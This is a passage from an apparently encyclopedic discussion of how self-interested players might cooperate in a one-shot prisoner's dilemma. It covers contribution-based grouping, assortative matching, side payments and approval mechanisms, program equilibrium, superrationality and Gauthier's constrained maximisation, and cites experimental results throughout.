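| Choices to contribute everything | 83.3% | 76.0% | 75% | 44.8% |
| Choices to contribute nothing | 16.7% | 7.1% | 25% | 10.9% |

Mean contributions reached the predicted level by the second round and stayed high until the end, but individual choices fit the prediction much less well. Subjects made zero contributions less than half as often as predicted and instead contributed intermediate amounts, which the theory rules out. These amounts made up 44% of all choices with m = 0.3.

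One reason may be that contributing is riskier when m is low. In the predicted equilibrium, a contributor expects 110 tokens with m = 0.3, but gets only 30 if they are placed in the group with the three free riders. With m = 0.5, a contributor expects 180 and gets at least 100, which is what each player would get if nobody contributed. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues suggest that subjects hedged by contributing intermediate amounts when m was 0.3.

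The free riders were not a fixed group, either. Most subjects switched between contributing everything and nothing, with no clear pattern, and Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues found no evidence that they were randomising as a mixed equilibrium requires. The theory predicts how many people will free-ride but not which ones, and the subjects somehow came close to that number without communicating.

The theory concerns a single round, whereas these subjects played 80 rounds with the same eleven people and saw everyone's contributions after each one. Past contributions did not get anyone into a better group, but subjects could still learn from earlier rounds, or contribute in the hope that others would keep contributing. Contributions reached the predicted level quickly, so slow learning is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that subjects ignored the future. The experiment also had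 no comparison sessions with random groups, so we cannot measure the effect of the ranking directly from its results.

### Mistakes in the ranking

A real organiser will sometimes misjudge who contributed. Suppose the organiser ranks the four collectors correctly with probability a and otherwise pairs them at random. If three send, each sender expects 5/3 in either case, because the keeper is equally likely to meet any of them. A sender who switched to keeping would get nothing from a correct ranking, but 2/3 × 4 = 8/3 on average from random pairing. Sending is therefore better if

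5/3 > (1 − a) × 8/3, or a > 3/8.

With twelve collectors, eleven of whom send, a only has to exceed about 0.28. The incentive to send can therefore remain even if the ranking fails more often than it works.

Nax, Murphy and Helbing (2014), in *Stability and welfare of 'merit-based' group-matching mechanisms in voluntary contribution games*, study the general case and ask which equilibrium is likely to last. Players in their model revise their choices one at a time, almost always choosing the best response to what the others are currently doing but occasionally doing the opposite by mistake. As mistakes become very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the "stochastically stable" equilibrium, the one that takes the most mistakes to leave.

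With the four collectors, a single mistake can end universal keeping, because once one collector sends by mistake, a second does better to send as well, and then so does a third. Leaving the equilibrium with three senders takes two mistakes. If only one sender stops, both keepers do better to send, which restores the equilibrium. If a second sender also stops by mistake, the last one does better to stop too. The equilibrium with three senders is therefore the stable one whenever a is above 3/8.

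In general, the accuracy of the ranking has two thresholds. Below the first, universal free-riding is the only equilibrium. Between the two, equilibria with high contributions also exist, but universal free-riding is the only stochastically stable outcome. Above the second, the equilibrium with high contributions is the stochastically stable one.

The thresholds can differ because cooperation is harder to start in bigger groups. Nax and colleagues give the example of 16 players in groups of four, each with an endowment of 1, and m = 0.4. Even if the ranking is perfect, a player who joins a single contributor gets 0.8 but would expect 1.08 by holding back. A player who joins two contributors gets 1.2, which is more than the 1.11 they would expect by holding back. So at least two players have to contribute by mistake before anyone else has a reason to contribute.

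In this model, an unlucky contributor can end up with less than if nobody had contributed, as happens to the sender who meets the keeper. Nax and colleagues find that once ranking accuracy passes the second threshold, increasing it further raises inequality without raising total payoffs.

Differences in wealth can be a bigger problem than noise. In *Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* (2017), when players all have different endowments and can contribute any fraction of them, the only equilibrium is for everyone to free-ride. If several players contributed the same amount and risked being placed in the mixed group, the richest of them could avoid it by contributing slightly more. Once safely ahead, that player could cut back again. Equal endowments prevent this because everyone has the same maximum contribution.

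If players must contribute all or nothing, equilibria with high contributions can exist even when their endowments are unequal. The richest players fill whole groups and contribute, while the poorest free-ride together, so no contributor shares a group with a free rider. However, the poorest players gain nothing, and inequality grows. In one example with 16 players, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rose from about 0.09 to 0.18.

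Limiting players to contributing all or nothing also makes cooperation less sensitive to noise in the ranking. In simulations with equal endowments that started from universal free-riding, a perfect ranking produced high contributions whether players were limited in this way or could choose any amount. At an intermediate level of noise, players limited to all or nothing still contributed at a moderate rate, while those who could choose any amount contributed very little.

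### Bergstrom's index of assortativity

The organiser's ranking is one form of assortative matching, in which cooperators meet cooperators more often than chance would produce. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, introduced a way to measure it. Let p_C be the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, and p_D the probability that a defector does. The index of assortativity is the difference between them:

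a = p_C − p_D.

It is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if each meets only their own kind. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out what follows for a population in which a share x cooperates. Every meeting between a cooperator and a defector is also a meeting between a defector and a cooperator, so x(1 − p_C) must equal (1 − x)p_D. Solving this together with the definition of a gives

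p_C = a + (1 − a)x and p_D = (1 − a)x.

A cooperator earns p_C × b − c on average and a defector earns p_D × b. The difference is ab − c, so cooperators do better if

a > c/b.

In the postal swap, a has to be above 1/4. For example, if a = 0.5 and 40% of the population cooperates, cooperators meet other cooperators 70% of the time and defectors meet them 20% of the time. Cooperators earn 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 and defectors earn 0.8.

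The same formula applies to the ranking organiser. If the ranking is correct with probability a and random otherwise, the index in a very large population is about a, because a correct ranking creates at most one mixed pair. The accuracy needed to sustain sending therefore falls towards 1/4 as the number of collectors grows.

The index can change with the share of cooperators in the population. Bergstrom also considers players who choose partners by imperfect signs of each other's type. Suppose everyone carries a label that is right nine times in ten, and people pair up with others who have the same label. If half the population cooperates, the index is 0.64. If 99% cooperates, it is only about 0.07, because nearly everyone labelled a defector is then a mislabelled cooperator, so even a correctly labelled defector usually meets a cooperator. With the payoffs of the swap, cooperators do better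 than defectors only when they make up between about 5% and 95% of the population. A small minority of defectors therefore survives, for much the same reason as free riders do under the ranking.

Sobkowicz objects that cooperators know their own type and would refuse a partner who looks like a defector, even if they looked like one themselves. In his version of the model, stable populations are either all cooperators or all defectors.

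### Matching on actions and matching on types

In Bergstrom's model, individuals are "hardwired" to cooperate or defect, and the type with the higher payoff reproduces faster. Cooperators spread when a > c/b. Whether this condition also gives a maximiser a reason to cooperate depends on what determines the matching.

Suppose that in the earlier population, with a = 0.5 and 40% cooperators, people meet others of their own type because both inherited the type from the same parents. If a cooperator kept the record just once, their partner would be the same person and would still send with a probability of 0.7. If an organiser instead matched people by what they had actually done, keeping the record would reduce that probability to 0.2.

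| How players are matched | Payoff from sending | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| By type, for a member of the cooperative type | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| By type, for a member of the uncooperative type | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| By action | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Under matching by type, each player earns 1 more by keeping than by sending, just as in the original argument for defection. Cooperators earn more on average because they have better partners, but they don't get those partners by cooperating. Under matching by action, sending is better by 1, even for a person who cares only about the coming payoff.

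Nax and colleagues distinguish their model in the same way from work on preferences that evolve under assortative matching. A selfish mutant in such a population would always free-ride, but a selfish player can have a reason to contribute when an authority groups players by contribution.

It isn't always obvious which kind of matching a model describes. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) distinguishes between assortment due to a population's structure and assortment due to choice. Structural assortment occurs, for example, when offspring resemble their parents and stay nearby. An individual who defected in such a population would keep the same neighbours for that round, as on a fixed network.

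Under selective assortment, a player looks at k possible partners and picks one. If everyone prefers a partner with the same strategy, a cooperator in the postal swap earns 3 − 4(1 − x)^k on average and a defector earns 4x^k. With two candidates and half the population cooperating, cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 1. But however large k is, a lone defector has only cooperators to choose from, so when x is close enough to 1, defectors earn about 4 and cooperators about 3, and defectors never disappear entirely.

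Izquierdo and colleagues allow players to observe either a partner's strategy or a reliable proxy for it. The two are very different for a maximiser, because a collector can keep the record and still have a sign that usually goes with sending, such as a friendly manner or a family name. The assumption that defectors prefer defectors is also hard to reconcile with maximising, since a maximiser who intends to keep the record would pick a partner who sends.

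### Who does the matching

In the experiment, a computer recorded every contribution without error and formed the groups before anyone received a payoff. Nax and colleagues assign this task to an "authority" and take no position on where such an institution comes from. They compare it to entrance examinations, trading desks at investment banks and professional sports teams, where good performers work with other good performers.

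These comparisons match the mechanism's incentive but not its timing. A student works for an examination now and benefits from able classmates over the following years, so a one-period maximiser would not study for it. The student can also stop working once admitted, whereas a player in the ranking mechanism has already contributed by the time the groups are formed. The mechanism gives a one-period maximiser a reason to contribute only because the same contribution both determines the player's group and is shared by that group, and the payoff arrives in the same period.

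Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues suggest that nobody has to impose the grouping from outside, since people could track contributions through "decentralized reputational scoring". High contributors may well find each other this way in practice. But as with recommendations in the linking model, players would be rewarded for a contribution only in a later round, which a one-period maximiser ignores. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues say a more realistic model should include such delays.

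Players might instead choose the rule themselves. Suppose four one-period maximisers expected three of them to send under the organiser's ranking. They would all vote for the ranking before the round began, because senders would expect 5/3 and the keeper 4, compared with 0 if everyone kept. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, model a population that repeatedly votes on how closely to match people by action. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better by meeting cooperators, so cooperators prefer closer matching and defectors prefer looser matching. People vote according to the payoff they have just received, and cooperation spreads or declines as the matching rule changes. In most cases, voting leads the population to either complete matching or none.

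Players can choose the rule by vote, but an organiser still has to apply it. The organiser must see what everyone has contributed, hold the contributions until the groups are complete, and prevent unlucky contributors from withdrawing. In this sense the ranking is an outside institution, even if the players chose it. The organiser needs less power than a court that fines defectors, because the ranking takes nothing from anyone and leaves the payoffs within each pair unchanged. But the organiser needs much the same information as the court, and if he knows which collectors sent nothing, he could in principle fine them.

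## Side payments, contracts and conditional commitments

An organiser who fines collectors for sending nothing changes the payoffs from outside. The collectors could also change the payoffs themselves by making binding promises before a single swap. Premise 5 would then be false. This explains cooperation among one-period maximisers only if they want to make the promises and somebody enforces them.

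### A promised payment

Suppose each collector promises to pay the other t if the other sends a record on Monday. A neutral third party holds the money and pays it out the same day.

| Promised payment t | Send to a sender | Keep against a sender | Send to a keeper | Keep against a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

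If the other collector sends, sending yields 3, because the two payments cancel out, and keeping yields 4 − t. If the other collector keeps, sending yields t − 1 and keeping yields 0. Sending therefore yields t − 1 more in both cases. It is a best response whatever the other collector does if t is at least 1, and the only best response if t is above 1.

A collector's promise does not change their own incentive to send, because they owe the money whenever the other sends, whatever they do themselves. If only one collector promises 2, the other will send, but the promiser will keep. The promiser then gets 4 − 2 = 2, and the other gets −1 + 2 = 1. Both do better than under mutual defection, but both will send only if each receives a promise.

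### Varian's compensation mechanism

The economist Hal Varian proposed a general version of this arrangement in 1994 and called it the compensation mechanism. In the first stage, the players simultaneously make binding offers to pay each other for cooperating. In the second, they see the offers and play the game. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, relate it to Ronald Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbouring farmer's crops. Even if the law allows the cattle to stray, the farmer can pay the rancher to let fewer of them stray, and both can gain if the damage exceeds what the straying is worth to the rancher. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is in both positions, because each gains by defecting and is harmed when the other defects.

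A one-period maximiser has a good reason to make an offer, because the other collector's parcel is worth 4 and a promise of slightly more than 1 is enough to obtain it. A larger promise would waste money. In the subgame perfect equilibrium of the swap, each collector offers exactly 1 and both send.

At that price, however, each collector gets the same from sending as from keeping, so the equilibrium requires both to send when indifferent. If payments must be in whole hundredths, there is a second equilibrium in which each offers 1.01 and sending is strictly better. A collector who doubts that an indifferent partner will send can therefore remove the doubt by offering the extra hundredth.

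### Experiments with promised payments

James Andreoni and Varian tested the mechanism in 1999. Their subjects played 15 rounds of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with changing partners, and then 25 rounds in which they could promise payments. According to Charness and colleagues, cooperation rose from 26% to 50%. In that game, as in the swap, greed and fear were equal for each player, so a payment just above the minimum made cooperation dominant.

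Charness and colleagues chose payoffs for which fear (the loss from cooperating with a defector) was greater than greed (the gain from defecting on a cooperator). In one of their three games, the first player's loss was 20 and the gain was 12. A promise to pay this player 16 for cooperating outweighs the gain but not the loss, so the player should cooperate only if the other is likely to. Once the promises are in place, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. A player can rule out mutual defection by reasoning that the other would have done better to offer more than 20, but few subjects are likely to reason that far.

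The experiments took place at the University of California at Santa Barbara, with 16 students in each of nine sessions. Each student played 25 rounds with randomly changing partners. Cooperation rates were between 11% and 18% without promised payments and between 43% and 68% with them. The lowest rate with payments was in the game where fear was largest relative to greed.

Promises that only just covered the temptation were much less effective than larger ones. Cooperation was lowest when the promises were too small to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when at least one promise was just large enough, and a further 18 to 38 points higher when both exceeded the minimum. Charness and colleagues compare a minimal promise to an offer of nothing in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse. The second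 player loses nothing by refusing, and can punish the first for being selfish. The theoretical solution to the postal swap, a promise of exactly 1, is also minimal, so real collectors would probably do better to promise more.

Students responded to the amount they would receive, while the amount they had promised to pay had no significant effect. This fits the calculation for the swap, in which only the promise a collector receives affects the incentive to send. But among promises compatible with a cooperative equilibrium, equal ones produced the most cooperation, which the calculation does not explain. In one game, both players cooperated in 77% of pairs with equal promises and in 40% of pairs whose promises widened the gap between their payoffs, though there were only about 20 pairs of each kind.

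The mechanism has done less well in more complicated settings. In *Does the Varian Mechanism Work?*, Hamaguchi, Mitani and Saijo (2003) tested it in an emissions-trading experiment and found that it did not work as the theory predicts. The size of the penalties strongly affected what subjects did.

It is also hard to tell how much promises would increase cooperation among strangers who play only once, because subjects in repeated experiments learn to defect when there are no promises. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people each made a single choice, with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as R increased from 3 to 6. A contract can raise cooperation less when so many people cooperate without one.

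### Approving the other's choice

*Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma* (Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa, 2018) replaces the payments with a veto. Each player chooses an action, sees the other's choice, and then approves or rejects it. If both approve, they receive the usual payoffs; otherwise, both receive the payoff from mutual defection.

In the swap, this arrangement is nearly the same as the courier who lets the collectors cancel, except that a cancelled swap leaves the collectors no better off than mutual defection would. A collector who sends gets 3 if the other sends and 0 if the other keeps, while a collector who keeps always gets 0. Premise 4 is false here, as it is with the courier.

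Predicting cooperation requires a little more than subgame perfect equilibrium. If both collectors send but each expects the other to reject, neither gains by approving, so mutual rejection is an equilibrium at that stage. Saijo and colleagues exclude it by assuming that players never choose a weakly dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Rejecting a partner who has sent is weakly dominated by approving, so both approve. Given that, keeping is weakly dominated by sending, so both send. The same assumption does not guarantee cooperation under Varian's mechanism, because neither action dominates the other when the promises are exactly at the minimum.

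Saijo and colleagues compared the two mechanisms at Osaka University. Each session had 20 subjects, who played 19 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A subject could contribute $10 or nothing, and each member of the pair received 0.7 times the total contributed. So each subject got $14 if both cooperated and $10 if both defected, while a lone defector got $17 and a lone cooperator $7.

With the approval stage, the cooperation rate was 90% in the first round and 93.2% overall, not counting cooperation that a partner went on to reject. With promised payments, it was 63.3% in the first round and 75.2% overall. The experiments with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma for comparison give the following picture:

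| Experiment | Ordinary dilemma | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian, promised payments | 26% | 50% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1, promised payments | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 2, promised payments | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 3, promised payments | 10.8% | 42.9% |
| Saijo and colleagues, promised payments | 7.9% | 75.2% |
| Saijo and colleagues, approval | 7.9% | 93.2% |

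Saijo and colleagues suggest that approval worked better because it is easier to think through. A subject has to consider only four situations in the approval stage, whereas promised payments can be combined in a great many ways.

The Osaka result is also much stronger than the one Nosenzo and Tufano obtained by letting students withdraw, perhaps because their students could give slightly less than a partner. Participants in Osaka had to contribute everything or nothing, and a sole contributor who approved would have lost $3.

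### Promises that serve the person who makes them

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) prove that players who can make any binding promise they like, at no cost, may still not reach the best joint outcome. In their model, two players simultaneously announce payments that can depend on both players' actions, including the payer's own.

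Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two people can each contribute to a public good, with these payoffs:

| Payoff to one player | The other contributes | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2 | −1 |
| Do not contribute | 4 | 0 |

If Ann and Ben each promise the other 2 for contributing, contributing is never worse than not contributing, and both can get 2. But suppose Ann changes her promise. She now offers Ben slightly more than 1 for every contribution, whether he makes it or she does. This has two effects:

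1. Ann would now have to pay Ben for her own contribution as well as for his, which cancels enough of the reward he promised her that she does better not to contribute.
2. Ben can see this. Contributing alone would normally cost him 1, but Ann's payment slightly more than covers it, so he contributes.

Ann gets nearly 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 2, and Ben gets almost nothing. Ben could do the same to Ann, so the promises of 2 are not an equilibrium. No equilibrium of this example is efficient, even though the players understand the game perfectly and a court would enforce any contract they wrote. Each player uses promises to increase their own payoff rather than the total. Varian's mechanism prevents Ann's manoeuvre by letting each player pay only for the other's action.

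In general, a player can pay the other P − S to cooperate alone and keep T − (P − S). This is more than R if greed (T − R) is greater than fear (P − S). In Jackson and Wilkie's example, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In the postal swap both are 1, so a player who makes this payment gets at most 4 − 1 = 3, no more than from mutual sending, and the cooperative outcome survives by Jackson and Wilkie's criterion. It would not survive if sending a parcel and getting nothing back cost only 0.5. One collector could then buy a parcel for slightly more than 0.5, send nothing, and get nearly 3.5, while the two together would get 3.5 instead of 6.

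Side contracts can even make outcomes worse. Jackson and Wilkie give an example of a game that has an efficient equilibrium only when the players cannot make promises. Their results are more favourable for three or more players. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that two players who make offers in turn can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type than two who make them simultaneously. Where free contracting fails, Jackson and Wilkie expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on the contracts people may write.

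### Conditional promises

A collector could also promise an action instead of money. Suppose one collector gives a courier a record, with irrevocable instructions to deliver it only if the other collector sends one too. The second collector learns of this before choosing. Sending now gets the second collector 3 and keeping gets 0, so the second collector sends, and both get 3. The instructions make premise 3 false for the second collector, because the first collector's action now depends on the second's.

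The second collector has to see the instructions before choosing. If the first collector could write them secretly, "never deliver" would earn 4 against a sender, and the second would foresee this and keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attempts to solve the dilemma with conditional strategies can produce larger games in which mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and secret instructions have this effect.

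Another problem arises if both collectors make their actions conditional. Suppose each tells the courier, "Deliver mine if and only if the other is delivering theirs." The courier can follow both instructions by delivering both parcels or neither, and has no way to choose. If one collector gives this instruction and the other says, "Deliver mine if and only if the other is not delivering theirs", the courier cannot follow both. These problems arise because the courier has to apply each instruction before the other can be applied.

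### Programs that read each other

One solution is to make each player's action depend on the text of the other's instructions rather than on the other's action. Each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), J. V. Howard introduced this idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz developed it formally in 2004.

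Suppose both collectors submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, send. Otherwise, keep."

1. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and sends. Both collectors get 3.
2. If one collector submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program keeps. The collector who changed programs then gets 0 at best.

Neither collector can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The reasoning isn't circular, because comparing two texts does not require predicting what either program will do. The collectors choose their programs simultaneously and swap only once, so patience is irrelevant. Premise 3 fails because each collector's action depends on the program the other has submitted. But if a collector could submit the matching program and then override it, keeping the record would yield a payoff of 4.

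This equilibrium is fragile, because two people who both want to cooperate will defect if one of them has added a space or written the same rule in different words. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that doesn't need an exact match. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise it simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. If both programs are of this kind, each simulation may start another, but each step has a probability ε of ending the chain. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both cooperate.

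Suppose a collector faces this program with one that sends with probability q. The collector receives a parcel with probability ε + (1 − ε)q and so expects

4[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 4ε + (3 − 4ε)q.

This increases with q as long as ε is below 3/4. With ε = 0.01, a program that always keeps earns 0.04 and one that always sends earns 3. Oesterheld compares the approach to tit-for-tat, with the simulated game in place of the previous round.

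Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use mathematical proofs instead of simulations in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. One of their programs cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, and the programs can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, they can therefore prove that both cooperate, and so both do. The two programs need not have the same code, and neither will cooperate with a program that defects against it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements.

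Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalised the idea in their 2010 commitment folk theorem. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device that responds to the other player's device. Every pair of devices leads to a definite result, which rules out circular promises. In any two-player game, all feasible payoffs that give both players at least what they can guarantee themselves can arise in equilibrium. Each player remains free to play without a commitment.

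In the swap, commitment devices could let one-period maximisers achieve payoffs of 3 each in a single round, or the lopsided 1 and 3.5 that patient players can sustain through repetition. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is in repeated games.

### Enforcement and the change of game

All these arrangements need someone to enforce the promises. A collector who has already received a parcel gains 1 by withholding a promised payment of 1. A one-period maximiser would therefore never pay voluntarily, and the other collector, foreseeing this, would ignore the promise. Similarly, someone has to make sure that the program a player submitted is the one that plays.

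Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. If a collector expects to receive a promised payment with probability e, the payment must be at least 1/e to make sending worthwhile. For example, a promised payment of 2 is enough if the third party pays out half the time.

The source of enforcement does matter. Jackson and Wilkie mention reputation, a bond left with a third party, and the courts. Reputation would bring back the later rounds that one-period maximisers ignore. A bond works within a single period, but a bondholder who was also a one-period maximiser would keep the money. Their honesty needs its own explanation, such as future customers or a court that can punish them. Moving the problem from the collectors to the bondholder still helps, because one trustworthy bondholder can serve any number of strangers who have no reason to trust one another.

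Binmore and Sugden's more basic objection is that the game has changed. This applies here because a promised payment of 2 makes sending the dominant choice, and because players in Tennenholtz's version choose programs instead of actions.

One reply is that self-interested players would change the game themselves if they could. A collector can offer slightly more than 1 for a parcel worth 4 without caring about the other person or the future. A player who prefers the original game need not promise any payment. In experiments by Charness and colleagues, students chose what payments to promise each other, and about 68% of the pairs of promises were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. The approval mechanism is less clearly voluntary because Saijo and colleagues imposed it on their subjects. But two maximisers would both agree to it if they expected it to raise their payoffs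 from 0 to 3.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that one-period maximisers can never cooperate, but it does not refute the argument for defection, which assumes that no such device exists. Self-interested players may also use a device badly, as Ann's promise to Ben illustrates. Other people may have good reason to deny players such a device. Two firms that would both profit from keeping prices high can be in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, and Charness and colleagues conclude that the law should be careful to prohibit side contracts in such cases.

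## Accounts of rationality that recommend cooperating in a single game

Contracts and commitment devices change what the collectors can do. Several philosophers and game theorists keep the original swap, with two moves, the usual payoffs and nobody to enforce a promise, but argue that the standard account of rational choice recommends the wrong choice.

### Reasoning from similarity

If two collectors face the same decision and both reason well, we might expect them to reach the same conclusion. In the 1960s, the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport used this idea to argue for cooperation. He reasoned that because the game is symmetric, whatever is rational for one player is rational for the other. Rational players will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation.

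The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called this reasoning "superrationality". A superrational player assumes that the other is superrational too and will arrive at the same answer. Two superrational collectors therefore send their records, because each gets 3 if both send and 0 if both keep. Against an ordinary maximiser, a superrational collector keeps the record.

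The shared answer can also be a probability. If both collectors send with probability s, each expects 3s, so they do best by always sending. But suppose a collector who received a record without sending one gained 10 instead of 4. Both would then do best by sending with a probability of 3/4, which gives each an average of 3.375, compared with 3 if they always send.

The collectors don't have to be exactly alike for similarity to matter. Let q be the probability that the other collector makes the same choice as I do, whichever choice that is. If I send, the other sends with probability q, and I expect 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1. If I keep, the other sends with probability 1 − q, and I expect 4(1 − q). Sending has the higher conditional expected payoff if

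4q − 1 > 4 − 4q, or q > 5/8.

| Probability q of the same choice | Expected payoff if I send | Expected payoff if I keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.625 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |

At q = 5/8, the other collector sends with probability 5/8 if I send and 3/8 if I keep. The difference is one quarter, which equals the threshold in the original discussion of premise 3.

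Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connects this argument to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars. An opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor has predicted that you will leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. You can take the opaque box alone or take both.

Lewis describes a prisoner's dilemma with the same sums. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. The other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction, so nobody needs to make one. Someone who thinks much as I do is an imperfect replica of me in the same situation, so their choice is evidence of mine. In the postal swap, the 1 that a collector saves by keeping the record corresponds to the thousand, and the partner's parcel to the million.

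Cooperation has the higher conditional expected payoff when the average reliability of the "prediction" is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger. In the swap, r is 1/4, so the threshold is again 5/8. With sums of a thousand and a million, the threshold is only 0.5005, so Lewis can say that even a very poor replica is good enough to create the puzzle.

### Evidence and influence

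Lewis would still take the thousand, and would defect in the prisoner's dilemma however alike the players were. By sending my parcel I may learn something encouraging about my partner, but I lose 1 and can't change whether my partner's parcel arrives.

The phrase "expected payoff" therefore has two readings. On the evidential reading, I weight each payoff by the probability of my partner's action given mine. On the causal reading, I weight it by the probability that my partner would take that action if I took mine. When neither of us can influence the other, the causal probability is the same whether I send or keep, so my expected payoff is higher by 1 if I keep.

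People who favour the evidential reading can point out that those who follow it seem to earn more. Among pairs of collectors who make the same choice nine times in ten, those who send earn 2.6 on average and those who keep earn 0.4. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis considers the same point about Newcomb's problem, where people who leave the thousand usually get the million. He answers that people never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it. Likewise, under matching by type, cooperators earned more only because they had better partners.

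Leslie (1991) thinks this reply gives too little weight to some of Lewis's own points. Leslie imagines a universe whose two halves are exactly alike, so that my double throws a stone whenever I do. I don't cause the double's throw, but I can make certain that it happens. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causation for getting things done. The argument is a serious one about perfect doubles, but it is less helpful to two collectors with q = 0.7, because neither can make certain of anything the other does.

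Similarity may also provide less evidence than it seems to. Suppose my partner and I resemble each other only in how generous we are. If I already know how generous I am, I can infer everything that our resemblance reveals about my partner, and my choice adds no further evidence. I should then keep the record on both readings.

In any case, strangers may not resemble each other enough for this argument to recommend cooperation. In Nosenzo and Tufano's experiment, cooperators expected only 17 percentage points more cooperation from others than free-riders did. If a collector's own choice changed their expectations by that much, sending would have the higher conditional expected payoff only if a parcel was worth about six times its cost. This comparison is rough because the figures describe different people in a different game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins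 cooperate more than strangers do, but there seems to be no suggestion that this argument is why.

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls that his mother used to ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He thinks that her question and Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on principles you could will as universal laws involve the same mistake, since one collector's decision to send doesn't make everybody send.

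The similarity argument is an objection to premise 3, since it treats the partner's action as dependent on one's own in the sense that matters for a decision. A one-period maximiser could accept it without caring about anyone else or the future. Such a player is defined as seeking the highest expected payoff, which leaves open whether expected payoff is evidential or causal. The player should send to a sufficiently similar partner if it is evidential, but keep if it is causal, as standard game theory assumes.

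### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation without treating a player's own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier thought the theory that people should always maximise their own utility was partly self-defeating. People who live by this theory, with whom others won't make agreements, often end up with less utility than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements.

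In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the action with the highest payoff, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people expected to do the same and defects against others. His argument for becoming a constrained maximiser and acting like one has three premises:

1. **Choosing a disposition.** People can choose how they are disposed to act, and it is rational to choose the disposition that will bring the highest expected payoff.
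2. **Partial transparency.** People are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance, though not perfectly.
3. **Acting on the disposition.** If it was rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to do what it requires when the time comes.

How transparent people must be depends on how many others are constrained maximisers. Let their share of the population be x. Suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and both send with probability m, and otherwise both keep. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained maximiser is fooled and sends with probability e. Constrained maximisers then earn 3xm − (1 − x)e on average and straightforward maximisers earn 4xe. Constrained maximisers do better if

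m/e > 1 + 1/(3x).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must cooperate successfully with one another at least 1.67 times as often as straightforward maximisers exploit them in order to do at least as well as straightforward maximisers. If only one in ten are, the ratio has to be about 4.3. For example, suppose half the population are constrained maximisers (x = 0.5), they cooperate in 80% of their meetings with one another (m = 0.8), and they are exploited in 30% of their meetings with straightforward maximisers (e = 0.3). A constrained maximiser then earns 1.05 on average, and a straightforward maximiser earns 0.60.

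This calculation does not depend on valuing future payoffs. A one-period maximiser would gain by adopting the disposition if they could do so in time for their partner in the same period to notice it.

Ken Binmore doubts that people are transparent enough. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore 2006) calls the assumption that people can reliably signal their dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and says that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. The experiments in which people tried to judge strangers' intentions support him. If collectors were equally likely to send to either type, m and e would be equal and constrained maximisation could never have the higher payoff. But Gauthier was also thinking of people who know each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to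 deliberate in public.

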